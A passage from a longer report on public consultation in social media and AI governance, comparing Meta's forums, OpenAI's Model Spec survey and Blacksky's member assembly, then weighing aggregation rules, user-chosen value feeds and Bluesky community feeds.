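Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) announced the forums as a "new method for making decisions". The largest took place that December and concerned bullying and harassment in virtual reality. Over 6,300 people from 32 countries considered 56 proposals, according to *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab*. Participants read briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts, while a control group of similar size only answered the surveys.

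Participants' scores on a knowledge quiz rose by about ten percentage points. Their support for giving platforms access to video from members-only virtual spaces also rose, from 59 to 71 percent. Harsher measures drew less support, with 43 percent in favour of removing members-only spaces where bullying kept happening. At the end, 79 percent were confident that Meta would take the results seriously.

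Meta credits the forum with a direct role in adding "mute assist", an automatic speech detection tool, to the tools it offers creators of public virtual worlds. This is the only product change Meta names in its overview of its forums, which it updated in March 2026. Later forums covered generative AI, with 1,545 participants in 2023 and 887 in 2024, and AI agents, with 503 participants in November 2025. Meta says input on such long-term questions can take time to affect decisions.

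Meta has also described the forums more modestly since then. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), Meta says public feedback serves to "complement" input from experts and other stakeholders. That seems fairer, because Meta sets the agenda and decides what to do with the results. Neither Meta nor the Stanford researchers report whether harassment fell after the 2022 forum, so its measured effects are on the people who took part.

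OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on the company's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and a model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. The two rankings matched about 80 percent of the time. Most of the differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

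Researchers and models turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest as impractical or wrong in principle. The adopted changes affected the rules for real products, which was not an aim of either STELA or Huang and colleagues' experiment. But OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

It also focused on preferences that participants shared. If ten of the 1,000 participants had disagreed with the Spec every time, average agreement would have dropped by less than one point. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreements among participants matter and plans to study them. It says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

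### A community that writes its own rules

Blacksky, a Black-led community on the Bluesky network, gives its members more control. Organizers set up a version of Polis for a People's Assembly, and Blacksky (2025) credits 645 members with helping to shape its guidelines through the assembly. The guidelines prohibit posts that pit Black communities from different parts of the world against each other, and permanently ban people who pretend to be Black. A panel of the general public would probably not have proposed either rule.

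Black users, who would be a minority on most platforms, make up the whole electorate here. This largely removes the sampling problem for them as a group, but not for smaller groups among them. Black transgender members, for example, could still be outvoted on a rule that mainly affects them.

Members also influence the agenda. *Moderation on Blacksky-Only Posts*, a proposal that marisa wrote for the Blacksky team, says that the assembly identified private posts as one of the community's biggest needs. The team then asked members to vote on whether software, volunteers or a mixture of the two should moderate these posts. It promised that if members chose software, it would report quarterly on how often human moderators overturned the software's labels. Those reports would provide a useful measure of mistakes, which the other consultations lack.

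Bluesky itself has kept more control over the decision. Bluesky's *Building Healthier Social Media* mentions that the company asked for community feedback while rewriting its guidelines. Jonathan Bellack argues that the company should hand all its trust and safety work to an independent Community Standards Council, according to the Berkman Klein Center's summary in *Bluesky trust and safety is too important to be left to Bluesky* (2025).

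### Participation without power

In 1969, the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein arranged forms of public participation on a ladder with eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She put consultation on the fourth rung and classed it as tokenism, because people get a hearing but can't make anyone act on what they say.

| Consultation | Who set the agenda | Who had the final word | What changed | What anyone measured |
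|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELA | Researchers and experts | Researchers | A list of rules | Differences from developers' rules |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Researchers and participants | Participants' votes, above a cut-off set by researchers | An experimental model | The model's bias and abilities |
| Meta's 2022 forum | Meta and its partners | Meta | One moderation tool | Participants' opinions and knowledge |
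| OpenAI's survey | OpenAI | OpenAI | Parts of the Model Spec | Agreement with the existing rules |
| Blacksky's assembly | Members and organizers | Members and organizers | Community guidelines | No effect reported so far |

By Arnstein's standard, the Meta and OpenAI exercises are consultation. Collective Constitutional AI ranks somewhat higher because votes largely determined the principles, and Blacksky ranks higher still. Researchers also face the question of how much power to give participants in their own institutions. Simson and Long (2026) combined a workshop with a Polis poll about how to run FAccT, the conference that published Huang and colleagues' study. The process produced a report for the conference's leadership.

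Critics of participatory AI have made similar complaints. Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which a company gains credit for involving people while extracting their knowledge or labour. Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2022) accept that participation can empower people, but ask who mainly benefits and warn that companies can co-opt it. Fernando Delgado and colleagues (2023) studied published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, and found that projects mostly consulted people instead of giving them power over important design decisions.

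Some researchers who run such exercises share these concerns. Three of STELA's six authors also worked on Birhane and colleagues' paper, and Bergman and colleagues acknowledge in STELA that participatory methods can be extractive. They don't call their study fully participatory, because participants neither proposed the rules nor controlled how the researchers used them.

Participation-washing is hard to prove against any one company, since a company can listen sincerely and still reject what it hears. A better test is whether outsiders can trace a recommendation to a decision. OpenAI partly passes, because it published its data and discussed the changes it rejected as well as those it adopted. Tracing is difficult for Meta, which named only one change although its forum considered 56 proposals.

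### The cost of taking part

When communities gain more power, their members can also take on more work. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, dozens of people help run Blacksky, mostly without pay. The Blacksky team estimated that ten to fifteen volunteers could moderate about 100,000 images and videos a month. If they had to check every item, each volunteer would see 220 to 330 a day, which would take 37 to 56 minutes at ten seconds per item. Some of the material is also traumatic. The team gives this burden as a reason to consider software.

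Companies can more readily ease the burden of taking part. DeepMind paid STELA's participants, and Meta offers people internet access and childcare during its forums. These participants have the least power over the result but receive money or support, while many people who govern their own communities do it for free. This is a reason to fund communities such as Blacksky, though a platform that pays for a community's work could gain influence over it.

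### What organizers say in reply

The Behavioural Insights Team, which helped run Meta's forums, argues that the forums are feasible, allow informed discussion, and produce recommendations that a company can use. The 2022 results support the first two points. The third is weaker, because recommendations help people only if the company uses them.

A stronger reply is that participants see only part of the problem. OpenAI's participants judged individual answers, so they had no reason to consider whether a permissive rule might let someone manipulate voters on a large scale. Bergman and colleagues add that people's preferences aren't always ethical, and that community rules can conflict with human rights. They think deferring to experts may be necessary in such cases.

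People may also misunderstand technical choices. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers to use a dashboard with four fairness metrics for a job recommendation system. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, but the median score on a test of how the dashboard worked was only 40 percent beforehand and 43 percent afterwards. Participants' confidence in their understanding didn't match their scores.

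These results support asking people which harms matter without expecting them to choose a formula. They don't justify leaving the whole decision to engineers, who may not understand those harms.

Whether consultation improves a feed has not been tested, but a test could build on Huang and colleagues' method. A platform could ask a marginalized community to revise its hostility codebook, randomly assign users to feeds that differ only in whether they use the original or the revised version, and compare users' hostility and the amount of abuse they see. It could also score the same posts with both codebooks and ask community members to identify which of their harmless posts each would push down.

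## Alternatives to one objective for everyone

Most of these consultations tried to produce one set of rules for everybody. When users disagree about the rules, a platform can instead keep a single objective but change how it weighs one group's gains against another's losses, or it can let communities and individual users choose their own objectives.

### Combining groups without averaging

Suppose a platform must choose between two rankings, P and Q. Everyone currently rates the feed 50 out of 100, and the table shows how they would rate it under each ranking.

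| Ranking | Majority (90% of users) | Minority (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 52 (+2) | 42 (−8) | 51.00 |
| Q | 50.8 (+0.8) | 51.5 (+1.5) | 50.87 |

P, the earlier example, does well on average but leaves some people worse off. Q does almost as well on average and leaves nobody worse off, but a platform that maximizes the average will choose P.

Under the max-min rule, which Rawls expected people to choose behind the veil of ignorance, only the lowest rating counts. That rating is 42 with P and 50.8 with Q, so the platform would choose Q. The rule is simple but extreme. If a third ranking raised the majority to 70 and the minority to 50.7, the platform would still have to choose Q. Each majority user's rating would be 19.2 points lower to keep the lowest rating 0.1 points higher.

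A milder approach counts everyone but gives extra weight to people with low ratings. With a geometric mean, the weight of a point is inversely proportional to the person's rating, so a point counts about 1.24 times as much for someone at 42 as for someone at 52. A harmonic mean uses the square of the rating, which raises the ratio to 1.53. The platform could also set a floor, such as a rating of 45, and choose the ranking with the highest average among those that keep every group at or above it.

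| Rule | P | Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 51.00 | 50.87 | P |
| Geometric mean | 50.90 | 50.87 | P |
| Harmonic mean | 50.79 | 50.87 | Q |
| Max-min | 42 | 50.8 | Q |
| Floor of 45, then average | Ruled out | 50.87 | Q |

Giving extra weight to the worse off therefore doesn't always protect them, since the geometric mean still favours P. If nobody had proposed Q, both weighted means would also favour P over the current feed, because both score P above 50. Only max-min and the floor would reject P. So a platform that wants to protect a small group may achieve more by finding an option like Q, perhaps by asking the group what causes its loss, than by adjusting the weights.

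A floor is easy to explain, but somebody has to decide how high to set it. P would pass a floor of 41, for example. A floor also gives no further help to a group just above it.

A platform can compute an ordinary average without knowing who belongs to which group, but it needs that information to apply the other rules to groups. It could instead apply them to individuals, by comparing the lowest tenth of ratings among users randomly assigned to P with the lowest tenth among those assigned to Q. In this example, that would reveal the loss, because the lowest tenth of ratings under P would all be 42. On a real platform, people start from different ratings, so a minority whose ratings fell from 70 to 62 might never enter the lowest tenth.

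The platform must also assume that different people's ratings are comparable. Suppose the minority's members, out of politeness, rate every feed 20 points too high. They would report 62 under P and 71.5 under Q. The average still favours P, since both averages rise by 2. But the majority now has the lower rating under both feeds, at 52 under P and 50.8 under Q, so max-min switches to P although nobody's experience has changed.

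Suppose instead that the minority's members understate every change by half, so that their 8-point loss is really 16 points and their 1.5-point gain is 3. The true average gain is then 0.2 points under P and 1.02 under Q. A platform that relied on the reported average would wrongly choose P, but max-min would still choose Q. Using an average requires gains to be comparable across communities, max-min requires levels to be comparable, and the weighted means require both. A floor can avoid this problem if it limits something countable, such as the share of a community's harmless posts that the system pushes down.

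Cissé and Mouhoub (2026), in *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization*, built constraints of this kind into a recommender. Their method merges users with similar ratings only if the gap between groups, the variety of the list and each group's share of relevant items stay within set limits. On data about computer science authors, standard methods that add up each author's rank across users recommended no women, while the new method had the smallest gap of the methods tested. On data from a dating site, it didn't reduce the gap. Cissé and Mouhoub connect this result to earlier findings that equal outcomes are not always the right target when groups want different things.

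All their tests used binary gender labels. Their standard for inclusion is also weak for small groups, because it requires only that the share of the list each group finds relevant match that group's share of users. In a list of 20 posts, a group with a tenth of the users would need to find two relevant, while a group with nine tenths would need to find 18.

### Why personalization is not enough

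Personalized feeds still depend on patterns across users, so a small group's tastes can get lost even on a platform that could say it has no single objective because each user gets a different feed. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) model how this happens.

Suppose 90 users rate football posts 5 and ignore poetry, while 10 users rate poetry posts 5 and ignore football. A recommender with limited information summarizes these ratings by their strongest patterns. A pattern's strength here is the rating times the square root of the group's size, so football's is 5√90 ≈ 47 and poetry's is 5√10 ≈ 16. If the recommender keeps only the strongest pattern, it will recommend football to everyone, including the 10 users who like only poetry.

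Fedorova and colleagues prove that majority users can sometimes correct this by deliberately interacting with the minority's content. They have to do it enough for the system to learn the minority's preferences, but not so much that it misclassifies them as minority users. In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, 80 percent of the mainstream readers boosted ten niche books and their authors. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

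People already try this. In a survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 of 100 users had interacted with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. But this remedy makes a minority depend on the goodwill of people who don't share its tastes. Letting the minority's members tell the system what they want would be more reliable.

### Choosing values directly

*Alexandria* tested this with a browser extension for X. The researchers collected 145 values from six published value systems, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a taxonomy of what Reddit communities care about. They removed values that a model couldn't identify in a single post, merged those that tended to occur together, and ended up with 78. A language model rates each post 0, 1 or 2 for each value a user has selected, and the user gives the value a weight between −1 and 1. The post's score is

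score = Σ (rating for a value) × (user's weight for that value)

If a user gives "Equality" a weight of 1 and "Cheerful" a weight of 0.5, a post that strongly expresses equality but no cheer scores 2, and a post that strongly expresses cheer but no equality scores 1. The angry post about closed polling places could rank high for this user and low for someone who gives equality a negative weight.

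Twelve people tried the extension in interviews, first with one of the six value systems and then with the full library, and ten preferred the library. A larger experiment randomly assigned 257 people to the library or to one of the six systems. Those with the library set weights for almost half of its 78 values on average. 32 percent of them chose even the least popular value, which suggests that people's wishes vary too much for a short list to cover.

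People with a single system left 84 comments about values they missed, and 55 of these named something the full library contained. But the library still lacked some values that matter especially to some marginalized users, including "queerness", "ally-ship" and "cultural values". This may be because the researchers started from academic lists. They suggest letting communities add their own values, but leave open who would decide which ones to accept.

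Whoever decides which values to offer also influences what people choose. People who saw "Equality" in a single value system gave it an average weight of 0.50, while people with the full library gave it 0.07. The researchers think the second group may have replaced "Equality" with more specific values, such as tolerance and compassion.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could tell that a feed followed their values. In their first experiment, 141 X users saw pairs of unlabelled feeds made from their own timelines, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the feed ranked by their value 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the second, 250 users set their own weights for values with sliders. Those who changed one value recognized their feed 72.6 percent of the time. The rate fell to 61.5 percent for those who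 changed more than one, but did not decline significantly further as they changed more.

If people either recognize a feed or guess, a success rate of 72.6 percent means they recognized it in about 45 percent of trials, because half the guesses in the other 55 percent would be right. A rate of 61.5 percent means they recognized it in only 23 percent. So users who adjust several values at once usually can't see that the system has done what they asked. They would also struggle to notice if a model had misread their community's posts.

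In the first experiment, recognition was about 90 percent for caring but only 47 percent for "interpersonal conformity", defined as avoiding upsetting or harming other people. The second figure is a rough estimate because only 17 people had a feed ranked by that value, but the value is one of the closest to what a hostility score is meant to protect. Both experiments lasted a single session, and people can recognize a feed without being better off with it.

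### Feeds that communities run

Bluesky, a microblogging network with over 45 million users, has let anyone create and share a feed since 2023. It also splits moderation into separate roles. According to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), labelers attach labels to posts and accounts, feed generators select posts, and the app acts on the labels. A community can therefore run its own feed and labeler without building a social network.

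*Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) analysed 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-creation tools. It counted a feed's likes as subscribers because Bluesky doesn't reveal who views a feed. About 44 percent of the feeds had no likes. The rest had a median of three, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000.

Some feeds with few subscribers may still serve a small community well. But most feeds collect posts that contain chosen keywords, so their creators are selecting topics rather than setting a societal objective. Keyword matching also can't distinguish a friendly use of a reclaimed slur from an attack. Only three of the 24 creators had built their own systems instead of relying on other people's tools.

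Bluesky's own Discover feed also has an advantage over custom feeds because it draws on records of clicks and views that most outside creators lack, though Bluesky has begun to share some of this data. Creators also complained that new users don't learn that custom feeds exist. As Zhou and colleagues were finishing their study, a personalized "For You" feed became the most liked custom feed on the network, so many people who can choose seem to want something close to what the large platforms already offer.

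Blacksky, the Black-led community whose assembly helped to write its guidelines, began as one of these feeds and has gone further than most. In October 2025, Sheffield (2025) reported in *User ban controversy reveals Bluesky's decentralized aspiration isn't reality* that even the largest alternative network had not become independent of Bluesky. Rando (2026) reported in *Blacksky Isn't Just Another Bluesky. Here's the Difference* that by August 2026 Blacksky had its own app, infrastructure and moderation, and more than 3 million members. People can use the app with a Bluesky account and still read and reply to posts across the wider network.

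Blacksky's moderators explicitly look for misogynoir (hatred of Black women), anti-Black harassment, ableism and fatphobia. Coghill (2026), in *Reflections from the Trust and Safety Research Conference at Stanford!*, reports that research on digital misogynoir helped shape this work. Many of the labels came from votes and feedback in the assembly. Members can also write posts that only the community can see, and the app lists topics trending among members rather than across the whole network.

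At Blacksky, the people whom outside raters tend to misjudge decide what counts as abuse. This is closer to what many critics of fairness metrics ask for than anything a large platform has done. But Rando writes for Blacksky. Nobody has published a comparison of how much abuse Blacksky's members see there and on Bluesky, or of how many harmless posts each service wrongly labels.

### When other people bear the cost

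A choice of feed is a private matter if it affects only the reader. But a value such as less partisan hostility is partly a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they help provide it. Someone who reads a calmer feed may write calmer posts, which other people then read.

Suppose 101 users can each accept a hostility penalty. Accepting it makes a user's own feed 1 point less enjoyable but gives each of the other 100 users 0.02 points, because the user writes fewer hostile posts. If everyone accepts, each person gains 100 × 0.02 = 2 points and loses 1, for a net gain of 1 point. But a person who opts out while the others accept keeps the full 2 points. If everyone opts out for this reason, they all miss the 1-point gain.

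The objection depends on how much the content people read affects what they write, and the evidence is mixed. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues randomly hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The experiment ran in 2022 with 742 participants, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). Participants who saw less toxicity wrote less toxic posts, which supports the objection.

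Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, found a weaker effect in a far larger experiment. A video platform in India replaced personalized recommendations with random ones for 2 million users and left the feeds of 6 million others unchanged. Over a month, treated users saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts, mainly attacks on the country's Muslim minority, and shared 20 percent fewer. But they were 18 percent more likely to share a toxic post if they saw one. In Kalra's model of their behaviour, a 1 percent cut in exposure reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16 percent, so halving exposure would reduce sharing by about a tenth.

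The two studies measured different behaviors, writing hostile comments and sharing videos. Together they suggest that one reader's choice affects others, but perhaps not by much for most people.

A larger problem is that the most abusive users may opt out. Suppose a tenth of users produce 60 percent of the abuse on a platform, and a calmer feed would cut anyone's abuse by a fifth. If everyone used it, total abuse would fall by 20 percent. If the most abusive tenth opted out, it would fall by only 0.4 × 20 = 8 percent. These figures are invented, but Kalra found that the users who had previously seen the most toxic content accounted for most of the fall in toxic sharing. Those users are also the least likely to choose a calmer feed.

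Targets of abuse can use a feed or labeler that hides the abuse, whatever feeds their harassers choose. This keeps them from seeing it but doesn't stop other people from reading lies about them or joining in. Harassers can use the same tools. Zhou and colleagues note that people may not know that their posts appear in a custom feed, so a hostile group could build a feed that collects its targets' posts. Posts that only a community can see offer better protection, but potential allies can't see them either.

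The public-good objection is therefore a good reason not to leave everything to individual choice, but it doesn't show that a single objective would work much better, because people can also opt out of that objective by leaving the platform. In Kalra's experiment, the random feed cut total time on the platform by 35 percent, and the most affected users reported spending more time on other apps. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also found that participants moved to platforms where the extension didn't hide anything. If one platform adopts a strict rule, its most hostile users may move to another with weaker rules.

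### Unpaid work and separate publics

Letting users choose also gives them work that a platform would otherwise do. The creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed were mostly unpaid hobbyists who wrote the filters, blocked spammers and promoted their feeds themselves. One had sent thousands of messages to attract members and admitted that this couldn't continue. A developer whose free tool hosts thousands of feeds had about 150 sponsors, but their donations no longer covered server costs.

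Blacksky relies on subscriptions. Its funding page shows that it receives $6,158 of a $7,500 monthly goal, which is about a fifth of a cent for each member it claims. Blacksky also offers software, described in its *Acorn*, that other communities can use to run their own feeds and moderation. These communities don't have to build everything themselves, but they still need people to moderate.

Users whose tastes match the default feed can ignore the settings, but users it serves badly have to find another feed, learn which labels to trust and keep both up to date. Asking marginalized users to fix their own feeds could therefore be unfair in the same way as asking them to block their own harassers.

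Choice may also divide people into separate publics. *Alexandria* warns of a "values-based filter bubble", in which users promote only the values that fit their ideology. Suppose 60 percent of the people outside the campaign against the voting law mute posts about equality. The campaigners' counterpublic can then reach at most 40 percent of outsiders, even if its own feed is excellent.

Community feeds don't have to divide people. One creator of a board game feed said it automatically includes strangers' posts that mention the hobby, so members can welcome people who had never heard of the feed. Blacksky's members can still take part in the wider network. A shared network with several feeds may be less divisive than several separate networks, although people can still mute each other.

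### Shared floors and defaults

One way to address these problems is to set a few rules for everyone and let communities make their own choices within them. A platform could require a hostility penalty (λ) of at least 0.1 and let each community raise it to as much as 0.5. A post with an engagement score of 10 and a violation score of 20 would score 8 under the minimum penalty and 0 under the maximum. Communities could also decide how to treat slurs they have reclaimed, but none could exempt threats against outsiders.

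This addresses part of the public-good problem, since users can't opt out of the minimum. It works best if the shared rules cover conduct that nearly everyone rejects. If the minimum penalty used the PolitiFeed codebook, the angry post about closed polling places would still lose points everywhere, and the dispute over whose idea of hostility the platform enforces would return. A platform would also need a second kind of floor, like the one that ruled out P, to protect communities from the shared rules.

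Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest a similar limit on individual choice. Users could change how often a value appears in their feed, but only within a range based on everyone's feeds. If posts about equality make up between 2 and 12 percent of most users' feeds, someone who dislikes them could reduce them to 2 percent but not to zero. This would keep some contact between publics, though people who came to a feed to avoid certain posts might resent it. Kalra's simulations also support a mixture, since combining varied and personalized posts reduced the spread of toxic content while limiting the loss of users.

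*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes several untested ways to give people a choice over their feeds. Communities could publish feeds based on shared values, or users could select from audited ranking algorithms. Users could also vote each day on what the feed should promote, such as local news. The vote would be simple to run, but a group that makes up a tenth of users could lose every day.

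Defaults probably matter more than any of these options. Zhou and colleagues found 33 million accounts but only 1.3 million likes for custom feeds, so at most about 4 percent of the accounts had liked one. People can use a feed without liking it, but the low figure suggests that most keep the default. The default should therefore meet the floors for every community, and switching to another feed should take one step. The company that sets the default will still be choosing between rankings like P and Q for most of its users.
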